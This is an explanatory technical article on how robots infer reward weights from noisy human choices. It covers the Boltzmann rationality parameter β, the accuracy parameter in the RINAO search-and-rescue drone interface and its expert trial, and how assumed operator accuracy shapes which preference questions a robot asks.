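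- **Fix the size of the weights.** Akrour and colleagues require the squares of the weights to sum to 1. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, who adapt language and image models to individual users, use weights that are never negative and sum to 1. They then infer the temperature, which is 1/β, along with the weights.
- **Fix one weight.** In the factory example, the weight of time is −1 per second, so β can only mean sharpness per second of delay.
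- **Use a known reward.** In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), people first give feedback according to a reward function that the robot already knows. The robot chooses the β that makes this feedback most probable, and can then use it when the reward is unknown.

Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind reward-rational choice, calls β a "hacky hyperparameter" in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* and proposes inferring it together with the reward rather than simply picking a value. Inferring both still requires an assumption about scale, such as a limit on the weights or a prior belief about β.

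Limiting the overall size of the weights does not fully separate them from β when β differs between features. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature its own β for each question, because operators may pay attention to some features and not others. An operator who forgets to look at the distance between the robot arm and a person makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about it, since the product of β and the weight is zero in both cases. The robot can't distinguish these cases from the operator's choices, so it tries to control attention beforehand by telling the operator which features to focus on. It then sets β to a positive constant for those features and to 0 for the others.

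Under this assumption, an answer gives the robot no information about features it did not mention. If the operator considers them anyway, the robot will attribute the choice to the wrong feature. In the paper's user study, the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, which suggests that people follow them to some extent.

### Does β depend on the units?

Wilde and colleagues objected in 2019 that this type of model makes the operator's accuracy depend on how the designer scales the features. If two routes differ by 10 seconds and β = 1, the model predicts an accuracy of 99.995% when the robot measures time in seconds. If it measures time in minutes, the difference is 0.17 and the predicted accuracy is 54%. The designer could correct for this by multiplying β by 60, but a β from one project means little in another unless the features and units match.

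They also criticised the model for using absolute differences. It treats a 30-second delay the same on a one-minute trip as on a twenty-minute trip, although an operator might overlook the delay on the longer trip. Wilde and colleagues had to set β by hand for each scenario to simulate noisily rational operators with an accuracy of about 0.9 on their factory maps, because the same β did not give similar results across scenarios.

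A constant accuracy avoids both problems. Wilde and colleagues admit, however, that a planner assuming the same noise on every question may underuse accurate answers to easy ones. Their general method also lets the accuracy p depend on the two routes, so a designer can use the Boltzmann formula for p.

Shen and colleagues standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so changing seconds to minutes has no effect. The meaning of β then depends on the examples used to calculate the standard deviations. If a designer added a few extremely long routes, the standardised differences in travel time between ordinary routes would shrink.

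They also rescale each comparison so that the largest difference on any feature is 1. This prevents extreme comparisons from dominating, but it discards the size of the difference. A pair of nearly identical outputs is treated the same as a pair of very different ones if their features differ in the same proportions, which removes much of the distinction between hard and easy choices. Rescaling also limits how reliable any answer can be, to at most 62% at β = 0.5, the middle of their starting assumptions.

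Shen and colleagues estimated β times the weights (that is, the weights divided by the temperature), which is the quantity that choices can reveal. In simulations that followed the model's assumptions, their 90% intervals for this quantity contained the true values about 89% of the time after only 10 or 25 comparisons.

### Demonstrations, corrections and stop commands

Jeon and colleagues treat every input as a choice from a set of options and apply the Boltzmann formula to each type. They call this approach reward-rational choice.

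| Input | The operator's options | Reward used in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on the screen | The reward of each path |
| Demonstration | Every path the operator could have demonstrated | The reward of each path |
| Correction | Every push the operator could have made | The reward of the robot's path after bending it to fit the push |
| Stop command | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | The reward of halting there, or of the path the robot planned |
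| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the operator could have given | The average reward of the paths that obey it |

Suppose the factory robot sets off on the short route and the operator presses stop. The short route has a reward of −70 under the low-penalty weights and −100 under the high-penalty weights. If stopping has a reward of −95 because the parts arrive late, it is 25 worse than continuing under the low penalty and 5 better under the high one. With β = 0.1, the probability that the operator presses stop is 0.08 under the low penalty and 0.62 under the high one, so the stop command raises the odds of the high penalty by a factor of 8.2.

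Noisy rationality also assigns a likelihood to doing nothing, because that is one of the operator's options. If the operator lets the robot continue, the odds on the low penalty rise by a factor of 2.4. Four uninterrupted trips would raise them by a factor of 36, even if the operator was at lunch and could not have stopped the robot.

For a demonstration, the sum in the formula covers every path the operator could have shown. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so researchers approximate it, for example with a sample of paths. For an instruction, the formula compares what the operator said with other instructions they could have given. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but an operator who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The comparison therefore lets the robot infer that the operator probably did not want it to stay still.

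When an operator gives several types of input, each type can have its own β. Bıyık uses one coefficient for demonstrations and another for comparisons, so the robot can give more weight to a choice on a screen than to a clumsy demonstration by remote control. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the operator's choice of input type is also evidence. Someone who presses stop has chosen not to correct the robot's path, which suggests stopping was the better remedy.

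Robotics researchers still use this approach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The paper simplifies a correction to a choice between the corrected path and the robot's original one. A push then shows only that the operator prefers the new path to the old one, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' version a small push is also evidence against a larger one. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) extends the Boltzmann model to rankings, which it treats as a series of choices in which the operator picks the best behaviour, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

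Larian and colleagues also compared how much each type of input narrows down the reward weights. With five inputs of one type, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives. With unlimited inputs, comparisons left the smallest range and emergency stops the largest. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulated grid worlds, where demonstrations helped most at the start and comparisons were better for later refinement. Both teams let β tend to infinity, so they measured the information in perfect inputs. If real demonstrations have a much lower β than real comparisons, the early advantage of demonstrations could be smaller or disappear.

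## How does a search-and-rescue drone system discount a mistaken map point?

RINAO, the drone interface for wilderness search and rescue, limits the effect of a misclick in an obviously bad place by combining noisy rationality with a fixed accuracy. Ray and colleagues designed it to turn a few marks on a map into a reward for every cell, which a flight planner can use to decide where to search.

The test scenario was a search for a 23-year-old backpacker overdue in the Indian Peaks Wilderness in Colorado. Searchers had reported recent campsites in a northern and a southern valley, and another team was already covering the northern one. The operator had to send a drone on a quick sweep of the southern valley, mainly along trails.

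### How RINAO turns marks into rewards

The map database describes each cell by six features: roads, trails, structures, bodies of water, tree canopy, and flow lines, which are streams and other channels that carry water. A feature has a value of 1 in a cell that lies on it, and the value fades with distance:

feature value = exp(−distance / cell width)

The trial used cells 100 metres wide, so the trail feature is 0.37 at 100 metres from a trail and 0.05 at 300 metres.

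Operators can add their own features by outlining an area on the map, naming it, and building a statement from three menus, such as "Go west of the field" or "Don't go inside the canyon". The available relations are inside, near, outside and the eight compass directions. Each statement creates a feature whose value in a cell is the probability that the description fits that cell. This value changes gradually around the outline. Outlines can have up to 20 corners. If an outline bends inwards, the software cuts the shape into simpler pieces and uses the highest probability from any piece.

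A cell's reward is the weighted sum of all these features. Before RINAO uses any map points, it gives each weight a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over the weight's possible values. An operator can also mark a feature as a priority, which gives its weight a much higher starting value.

| Weight | Starting estimate | Second number in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped feature, such as trails | 0 | 10 |
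| Feature created by a statement | 1.5 | 6 |
| Any feature marked as a priority | 6 | 3 |

If the second number is a variance, as is usual in this notation, a prioritised weight has a standard deviation of 1.7 and is almost certainly positive. The weight of an ordinary mapped feature has a standard deviation of 3.2, so it could easily be positive or negative.

Finally, the operator places blue points on cells to visit and red points on cells to avoid. RINAO's basic likelihood for a "visit" point on a cell with reward r is the logistic function:

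P(visit) = logistic(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

The probability of an "avoid" point is 1 minus this. Both probabilities follow the noisy-rationality formula for two options with β = 1, where the cell has reward r and the alternative has reward 0. The likelihood covers only the cells the operator marked, so leaving a cell blank is not evidence against it.

Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives a belief about the weights that has no simple formula, so Ray and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces this belief with a bell curve. A search algorithm first finds the most probable set of weights, where the belief peaks. The software then measures how sharply the belief curves at that peak and uses a narrower bell curve for a sharper peak. This gives an estimated reward for each cell and a variance for that estimate.

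The interface displays the rewards as magenta circles, with larger circles for higher rewards, and the operator can change the inputs and try again. RINAO recalculates everything from the current inputs each time, so a mistaken point no longer affects the result once the operator notices and deletes it. The accuracy parameter matters for mistakes the operator does not notice.

### The accuracy equation

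Ray and colleagues give two reasons for adding an accuracy parameter: people often make mistakes, and they may respond to something that the map does not contain. Their parameter α is the accuracy p, and they assume that with probability 1 − p an operator who marked a place to visit actually meant to avoid it:

P(visit) = p × logistic(r) + (1 − p) × (1 − logistic(r))

They set p to 0.9 by hand, which gives:

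P(visit) = 0.1 + 0.8 × logistic(r)

The probability of a "visit" point now stays between 0.1 and 0.9, however bad or good the cell is. The same formula describes an operator who guesses at random on 20% of points and follows the logistic model on the rest. Half of the guesses are "visit", which produces the minimum of 0.1. The 20% is called the lapse rate, and it is twice the 10% rate of reversed answers because half of all guesses are right by luck.

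In the fixed-accuracy model, an accuracy of 0.9 makes every answer multiply the odds by 9. In RINAO, a point multiplies the odds by at most 9, because its likelihood stays between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose one candidate set of weights gives a cell a reward of 6 and another gives it −6. A "visit" point there favours the first candidate by 403 to 1 under the plain logistic model, but by only 8.8 to 1 under RINAO with p = 0.9. If the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the point changes the odds by a factor of 1.6 under the plain model and 1.5 under RINAO. RINAO therefore limits the damage from a mistake on an easy call while keeping the main advantage of noisy rationality, that close calls count for little.

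The accuracy p also has a different meaning here, because an operator with p = 0.9 is right 90% of the time only on cells with extreme rewards. On a cell with a reward of 1, the model assigns a 68% probability to a "visit" point.

### How hard one point pulls on the estimate

The Laplace approximation begins by finding the most probable weights, so the effect of a point depends on how strongly it pulls the estimate upwards or downwards. This pull is the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood. For a "visit" point in the plain logistic model it is:

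pull = 1 − logistic(r)

With p = 0.9 it becomes:

pull = 0.8 × logistic(r) × (1 − logistic(r)) / (0.1 + 0.8 × logistic(r))

| Current reward of the cell | P(visit), plain | P(visit), p = 0.9 | Pull, plain | Pull, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

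In the plain model, a "visit" point pulls harder on a cell's estimated reward the more it contradicts the current estimate. With the accuracy parameter, the pull peaks at 0.5 when the estimated reward is about −1.1, then shrinks at lower rewards as the model increasingly treats the point as a mistake. The software multiplies this pull by the value of each feature in the cell to get the pull on that feature's weight. A point 300 metres from the nearest trail has almost no effect on the trail weight because the trail feature is close to zero there.

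Suppose an operator has marked trails as a priority, so the trail weight starts at 6 with a variance of 3. The operator then mistakenly places an "avoid" point on a trail cell where every other feature is close to 0. The prior pulls the weight towards 6 while the point pulls it down, so the estimate settles where the weight equals 6 − 3 × the point's pull. The estimate falls to 3.1 in the plain model, but only to 5.94 with p = 0.9.

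The mistaken point also affects RINAO's uncertainty. In the plain model, every point reduces the variance, even one that contradicts everything else, so here the variance falls from 3 to 2.7. With p = 0.9, it rises slightly to 3.2, which is a more sensible response to contradictory evidence.

However, RINAO discounts a sincere "avoid" point as heavily as a misclick, even if the operator knows that a flood has washed out this stretch of trail.

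### When the belief has two peaks

The plain logistic model with Gaussian priors always produces a belief with a single peak, so the search algorithm has only one peak to move towards. Adding the accuracy parameter removes this guarantee. Several surprising points can have two good explanations: the operator made several mistakes, or the earlier estimate was wrong.

Suppose the operator in the trail example places four "avoid" points on such cells. Under the plain model, the most probable trail weight is exactly 0. With p = 0.9, the belief has one peak at 5.7, which would mean all four points are mistakes, and another at 0.45, which would mean the operator cares little about trails and may have selected the priority by accident. The two explanations are about equally probable.

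A search that starts from the prior estimate of 6 will normally climb to the nearer peak, at 5.7. The Laplace approximation then places a bell curve there with a standard deviation of 2.1. Under this curve, the chance that the trail weight is below 1 is only about 1%, compared with about 30% under the full belief. The drone would therefore follow trails with more confidence than the operator's inputs justify. The upper peak disappears only once the operator has placed seven "avoid" points.

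Ray and colleagues do not report whether second peaks occurred in practice. Real inputs have more features than this example, and the wide priors on ordinary features allow other explanations, such as that the operator placed all four points near a road. Starting the search from several estimates would often reveal a second peak if there is one, with little extra computation. Ray and colleagues also mention Gibbs sampling, which represents the belief by many random samples and can cover more than one peak, although it may be slow to move between them. They chose the Laplace approximation because it is fast and easily accommodates features that operators add during a mission.

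### Priorities and no-fly areas

The accuracy equation applies only to map points. Statements and priorities enter through the priors, and RINAO has no separate probability that the operator selected the wrong feature or compass direction. The variance of the prior allows for some uncertainty, but Ray and colleagues chose it to represent how much a feature matters.

The accuracy parameter, which protects a correct priority from wrong points, can also make a mistaken priority harder to correct. In the trail example, four "avoid" points would cancel the priority completely under the plain model, while with p = 0.9 RINAO might dismiss all four. Operators who notice the problem on the reward map can deselect the priority, which is much quicker than adding points against it.

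No-fly areas work the same way. When an operator draws one, the software creates a prioritised "Go outside" statement, which adds a reward of about 6 to cells outside the area and almost nothing to cells inside. But if the operator has also prioritised trails, a trail cell inside the no-fly area has about the same reward as an empty cell outside it. A planner that only maximises reward could therefore send the drone through the area if the route beyond offered enough reward. A no-fly area in RINAO is a strong preference, and the planner would have to exclude those cells separately to make it a hard limit.

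Map points can also weaken this preference. Each "avoid" point on empty ground outside a no-fly area is evidence that being outside is worth less than RINAO assumed. By the same arithmetic as for the trail, one such point would lower the weight of "outside" from 6 to 3.1 under the plain model, but only to 5.94 with the accuracy parameter p = 0.9. The parameter helps here even though the operator's point may be correct.

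### Where the value of 0.9 comes from

Ray and colleagues adjusted p and the priors by hand, using data from an earlier study and from pilot tests. They say that 0.9 assumes "a generally accurate user" while leaving room for error. They did not measure how often operators misplace points.

Researchers in other fields use the same kind of mixture. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* treats some of a participant's choices in a perception experiment as depending on what they saw, and the rest as lapses unrelated to it. Lapses show up most clearly as errors on easy trials. A model that omits them can misjudge a person's sensitivity because it attributes those errors to poor perception. A robot would make the equivalent mistake if it inferred a low β from a few misclicks.

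Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs on people's choices between short video clips and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They argued that people have a constant probability of error, which does not disappear when one clip is far better than the other. This 10% chance corresponds to p = 0.95 in RINAO's equation, so one answer could change the odds by a factor of up to 19. *B-Pref* (2021) gave its simulated teachers the same kind of constant error in the form RINAO uses, generating a noisily rational answer and then reversing it with a fixed probability. The simulated users in *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) also reverse up to 20% of their answers.

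Measured error rates vary widely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games but did considerable harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. *Crowd-PrefRL* cites a range of 12% to 37% from a 2019 study. These figures include errors on close comparisons, so they don't directly estimate 1 − p. Under RINAO's model with p = 0.9, a point contradicts the sign of the cell's reward 14% of the time when the reward is 3 or −3, and 32% of the time when it is 1 or −1. A value of 0.9 is compatible with the 12% to 37% range and somewhat pessimistic compared with the 5% to 10% range. But these studies measured errors in choosing between video clips, which is a different task from marking points on a map.

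### What the trial with ten experts measured

Ray and colleagues tested RINAO with ten public safety experts aged 22 to 79, who had a median of 13.5 years of experience. The experts used a tablet, one at a time, to give instructions for a search area of about 39 square kilometres. The researchers compared the resulting rewards with those from a standard 2004 method of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward weights from their behaviour.

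For this comparison, the experts drew their preferred flight paths from four launch sites. The method searched for weights that would make a planner's paths pass features similar to those along the experts' paths. It ran separately for each launch site and averaged the four sets of weights. Both methods used the same map features and the areas the experts had outlined themselves.

Five measures compared the inferred rewards with what the experts said they wanted:

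- **Free response.** The experts listed the features that mattered to them and ranked them. The score is the overlap between the expert's features and rankings and the algorithm's, divided by everything on either list.
- **Feature ranking.** The score is calculated in the same way, but the experts chose from the six map features and the statements they had entered.
- **Path choice.** The experts compared 12 pairs of prepared flight paths. The score is the share of choices on which the expert and the algorithm agreed.
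- **Best demonstration.** The experts drew an ideal path from each launch site. The score is the reward of that path, according to the algorithm, as a share of the reward of the planner's own best path.
- **Location error.** The experts rated 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit). The error is the squared difference between their rating and the algorithm's, divided by the algorithm's variance for that place and added up over all 21.

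| Measure | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Path choice (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Best demonstration (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Location error (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally good. It has nothing to do with the accuracy p.)

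RINAO had the better average on all five measures, but only two differences, in free response and location error, were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The two free-response scores were both poor and differed by 0.01. Some experts had misunderstood the question, and one listed "footprints", which the map could not contain. With five tests, a stricter threshold of 0.01 would be reasonable, and the location error result would not meet it. Ten people are also too few to detect moderate differences reliably, so the other three results do not show that the methods perform equally well.

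The location error is also divided by the algorithm's own variance, so an algorithm can lower its error by being less certain, even if its ratings are no better. The variance at a place has to be 40 for a rating that is off by one step to contribute only 0.025. RINAO and the baseline also calculate their variances differently, and Ray and colleagues suggest that RINAO's better result may come from how it handles uncertainty. Reporting the squared differences without dividing them would show how much of the advantage comes from more accurate ratings.

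RINAO's clearest advantage was speed. It inferred the weights in an average of 1.74 seconds, compared with 13.97 seconds for the baseline. It also used about 1.6% as many points, but this exaggerates the saving in effort, because an operator can draw a path containing many points in one stroke. The experts still found paths hard to specify, and one said it was difficult to choose a single route.

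On a standard usability questionnaire, RINAO scored 73 out of 100, where 68 or more is above average. The experts gave their lowest marks for how confident they felt using the system. Many of them revised their inputs after looking at the reward map, and one did this 17 times. These revisions probably removed some mistakes before the final calculation, so the remaining points may have been more accurate than the experts' first attempts.

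None of these results shows what the accuracy parameter contributes. Ray and colleagues kept p at 0.9 throughout and never ran RINAO with p = 1, which would have switched the parameter off. The baseline differed from RINAO in its inputs, its algorithm and its treatment of uncertainty, so any of these could explain a difference in the scores. No aircraft flew, so the trial also could not show whether a mistaken point would have sent a drone to the wrong place. The researchers could first test the parameter without new participants by recalculating the rewards from the same ten sets of inputs with several values of p, then adding deliberate errors to see how quickly the scores fall.

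### The earlier version without an accuracy parameter

RINAO's predecessor used the plain logistic likelihood. Ray, Laouar and colleagues described it in *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (2023) and presented it at a robotics conference in 2024. It was designed for drones (uncrewed aerial systems, or UAS) and already had priorities, statements, map points and the Laplace approximation. Operators drew on a paper map instead of a tablet, and the areas they outlined had to be simple shapes without inward bends.

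Five rescuers from a volunteer team in Boulder, Colorado, gave instructions for finding a missing fisherman. The researchers then simulated 400 searches for each rescuer, 100 from each of four starting points. An experienced search chief had helped decide where the fisherman was likely to be. The drone's planner balanced the rescuer's rewards against its changing estimate of the fisherman's location. The drone's battery limited how long it could search.

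The comparison drone used current methods. It flew to each "visit" point by the shortest route, then swept the outlined areas in parallel lines, and finally swept the whole map. The new system found the target in 57.6% of runs and the comparison drone in 39.1%. The new system did better for all five rescuers, by margins ranging from 5 to 31 percentage points.

The whole system worked better than a fixed search pattern in simulation, but these results do not show how much of the gain came from inferring the rescuers' preferences, because the two drones also had different planners. The new planner could change course as it learned where the target was not, while the comparison drone followed a fixed sequence. Testing a drone with the new planner but no operator rewards would have separated the two effects.

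The 2026 trial did not repeat the simulated searches, so RINAO has no success rate to compare with 57.6%. Both studies reported the location error, which averaged 0.015 for the five rescuers without the accuracy parameter and 0.025 for the ten experts with it. The people, terrain and interface differed between the studies, and adding the parameter changes the variance by which the researchers divide the error, so the higher average doesn't mean that the parameter made the estimates worse.

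The closest test of an accuracy setting used an older system from the same laboratory. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) simulated a drone chasing a moving target while a simulated person answered questions such as whether the target was north of a farm. The study varied the person's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, each from 0.3 to 0.95, with 50 searches for each combination. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect, although drones did slightly better on average when it was lower than the person's true accuracy. With only 50 searches, a capture rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

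The result also may not apply to RINAO, because HARPS used accuracy for reports about a target's location. A drone that receives a wrong report can fly to the location and correct its belief when its camera shows no target there. But if an operator marks the wrong place as worth visiting, the drone cannot use its camera to find out that the operator didn't mean to mark it.

### Corrected survey plans at sea

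Marine scientists face a similar problem when they plan surveys for underwater robots, because they must weigh the value of the data against risks such as collisions with ships. Somers and Hollinger (2015), in *Human–robot planning and learning for marine data collection*, let the robot propose a route and the operator improve it by moving a point. The robot compares the features of the two routes and adjusts its weights in the direction of the difference. In the basic version, every correction counts equally, so one bad correction can undo the progress from several good ones. Somers and Hollinger instead collect all the weights estimated so far, fit a bell curve to them and use its centre, or use the median when there are too few estimates to fit a curve. If five updates imply that data matters 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, −8 and 3.2 times as much as risk, the median is 3.0, while the average is 0.84.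 The method judges each correction by how well it agrees with the others, so it doesn't need an assumption about how accurate the corrections are.

The new version stayed closer to the true weights in 20 simulated trials of each version, with 16 corrections per trial. The corrections came from a real person, who often made a route worse without realising it. Somers and Hollinger suspect that people look at the points where a route turns and overlook the stretches in between. If so, many of the errors would be in the same direction, and neither a median nor a bell curve would remove them. *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the robot learned the person's preferences reliably within 10 to 15 corrections.

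Somers and Hollinger also tested the method on a lake in California with a robot that recorded depth and temperature. When the operator wanted deep, cool water, the robot learned a ratio of 2.47 between the two weights. The route it planned had a measured ratio of 2.48, compared with 2.45 for a route planned by a person. In two other tests, the robot's routes again resembled the person's, but neither came close to the learned ratio, because deep water in the lake was usually colder, so the two features could not vary freely. They left tests with a range of experts for later work. The thesis *Efficiently Learning Human Preferences for Robot Autonomy* adds a second method, in which operators rate and rank candidate plans.

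## How does assumed accuracy change which questions a robot should ask?

The experts who tried RINAO decided where to place points. Many other robots choose the question, and the operator only answers it. Every answer takes time, so the robot should ask the question it expects to learn most from, which is called active preference learning. The robot doesn't know the answer in advance, so it has to estimate how much it would learn by averaging over the possible answers. That estimate depends on how accurate it assumes the operator to be.

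### The information in one answer

The usual yardstick is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the robot expects "A" with probability q and "B" otherwise, the entropy of the answer is:

H(q) = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit when q is one half and 0 when the robot is sure of the answer. The expected information in an answer is then:

information = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy the answer would have if the robot knew the true weights

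A robot may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know the operator's preference, or because the operator makes errors. If the robot knew the true preference weights, only the uncertainty from errors would remain. Subtracting that entropy from the total entropy of the answer therefore leaves the information the answer is expected to give about the preference.

Let m be the robot's current probability that A is the better option. In the fixed-accuracy model, the operator says "A" with probability p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m), and the entropy of the noise is H(p) whichever option is better. The information from the answer is therefore H(p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m)) − H(p). It is largest at m = 0.5, where it equals 1 − H(p).

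| Accuracy p | Entropy of the noise | Most information in one answer | Fewest questions that could supply 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits | 207 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.12 bits | 51 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits | 22 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 6 |

Identifying one of 64 equally likely sets of weights takes six bits of information. An operator with an accuracy of 0.9 needs about twice as many questions as a perfect operator to supply those six bits, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 needs more than eight times as many.

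Choosing questions for an unreliable person is a version of twenty questions in which some answers are wrong. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) recounts an earlier proof that, with a fixed error rate, the best question always splits the belief in half. If several people answer, the most information they can provide per round is the sum of their individual limits, according to *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013). Two operators with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 could together provide at most 0.65 bits per round.

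If every candidate set of weights clearly favours one of the two options, the even split is best at every accuracy above one half, so the assumed value of p doesn't affect which question a robot should ask first. The assumed value does affect the robot's belief after the answer, and therefore the next question.

### Repeating a question, and when to stop

A robot that assumes p = 1 gains nothing from asking the same question twice. With a lower p, repeating a question can be the best choice. Suppose the factory robot assigns equal probability to penalties of 1, 1.4, 1.6 and 2 seconds for each metre among pedestrians. It can offer pairs of routes that break even at penalties of 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 seconds per metre, and it assumes p = 0.9.

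The robot first asks about the pair of routes that breaks even at a penalty of 1.5 seconds, because half the probability lies on each side of that value. The operator picks the route that avoids pedestrians, so the two higher penalties rise to 45% each. The robot then asks about the pair that breaks even at 1.8 to separate them, and the operator avoids the pedestrians again. The penalty of 2 seconds now has a probability of 88%, and the penalty of 1.6 has 10%. Asking about the pair at 1.8 again would give an expected 0.24 bits of information, compared with 0.05 for the pair at 1.5 and 0.03 for the pair at 1.2. A model that assumed error-free answers would have settled on 2 seconds after the second answer.

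The calculation assumes that the operator judges the repeated question afresh. If the operator is likely to remember the first answer, the robot can ask about different routes with the same break-even point, such as a 27-second detour that avoids 15 metres instead of a 36-second detour that avoids 20 metres.

A cruder method is to repeat every question a fixed number of times and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this method, and *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) still uses it. In the 2026 version, the number of repeats that guarantees N correct majorities, except with probability δ, is the smallest odd number that is at least:

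ln(N/δ) / (2 × (p − 1/2)²)

For 20 questions and a 5% risk that any majority answer is wrong, the formula gives 19 repeats of each question at p = 0.9, 35 at p = 0.8 and 75 at p = 0.7. It overestimates the number needed (nine repeats are enough at p = 0.9), but few people would patiently answer the same question even nine times. A Bayesian robot needs far fewer answers because it repeats only the questions whose answers are still in doubt.

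The assumed accuracy also affects when the robot should stop asking. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the information it is expected to provide, and the robot stops when the result is negative for every question. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for a robot that scores questions this way, because on average, earlier answers never increase the information a question can provide.

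Suppose a robot is choosing between two equally likely candidates and asks a question only if it expects the answer to provide at least 0.05 bits of information. With an assumed accuracy of p = 0.9, it stops once one candidate leads by two answers, when that candidate's probability is 98.8%. With p = 0.7, it stops at a lead of three answers, when the probability is only 93%. With p = 0.6, it never asks anything, because it expects only 0.03 bits from the first answer. A designer who underestimates operators' accuracy can therefore build a robot that never consults them.

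### Why close options teach little

Under noisy rationality, the noise depends on the options. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and A scores d higher than B under one and d lower under the other.

| Reward difference d | Information at β = 1 | Information at a fixed accuracy of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (no better option) |
| 0.2 | 0.007 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.53 bits |
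| 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 10 | 0.999 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the options are nearly identical, the operator can do little better than guess, whichever candidate is correct, so the answer provides almost no information. A robot that assumes a fixed accuracy still expects 0.53 bits from the same question and has no reason to avoid asking it.

Volume removal, an earlier selection rule that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues popularised in 2017, can favour such options even when the robot assumes noisy rationality. The robot stores a score for every candidate set of weights and multiplies each score by the likelihood of the operator's answer under those weights. This shrinks the total of the scores before the robot rescales them into probabilities, and volume removal selects the question expected to shrink the total most. If operators never made errors, a smaller total would mean that the robot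 had ruled out more candidates. But with noisy answers, the total also shrinks when every score falls by the same factor, in which case the robot has learned nothing.

For a question with two options, the expected reduction is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's predicted probabilities of each answer. Two identical routes always reach the maximum of one half, because each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate. Either answer therefore halves every candidate's score and leaves the robot's belief unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues proved this in 2019. They point out that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search algorithms used with it got stuck on other questions before finding this uninformative one.

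In the factory example with β = 0.1, the robot expects the operator to choose the long route over the short one with probability 0.43. Volume removal gives this question a score of 0.489, but gives 0.5 to a question that offers two copies of the short route. Information gain ranks the two questions correctly, at 0.30 bits and 0 bits. The volume-removal score depends only on how well the robot can predict the answer. Information gain also subtracts the operator's own uncertainty, so it favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the operator can give easily.

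Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching past obstacles, using 100 random sets of reward weights. With information gain, learning was faster on all four tasks, and the simulated operators gave fewer wrong answers. But they gave only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen questions, so the volume removal questions must have been unusually hard.

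The researchers also tested the rules on people, 15 with simulated robots and 12 with a real one. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) extended the comparison and again favoured information gain.

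Information gain remains a standard way to choose questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses it to pick pairs of movements, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adapts it to rewards represented by neural networks. Designers can also use it to decide whether to ask for a comparison or another kind of input.

### Where information gain goes wrong

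The measure is reliable only if the model of the operator is accurate. With a constant β, the ordinary noisy-rationality model favours options that are far apart, because it predicts that people compare them almost without error. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle when options are so different that they have little in common to compare.

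In their model, the operator has an ideal option in mind, and the error in judging any other option grows with its squared distance from the ideal. With the noise parameter at 0.5, the predicted accuracy is 71% for comparing two options at squared distances of 1 and 2, but only 53% for two at 10 and 11. A robot using this model chooses options a moderate distance apart. If operators do find very different routes hard to compare, a robot with a constant β will overestimate how much it learns from asking about them.

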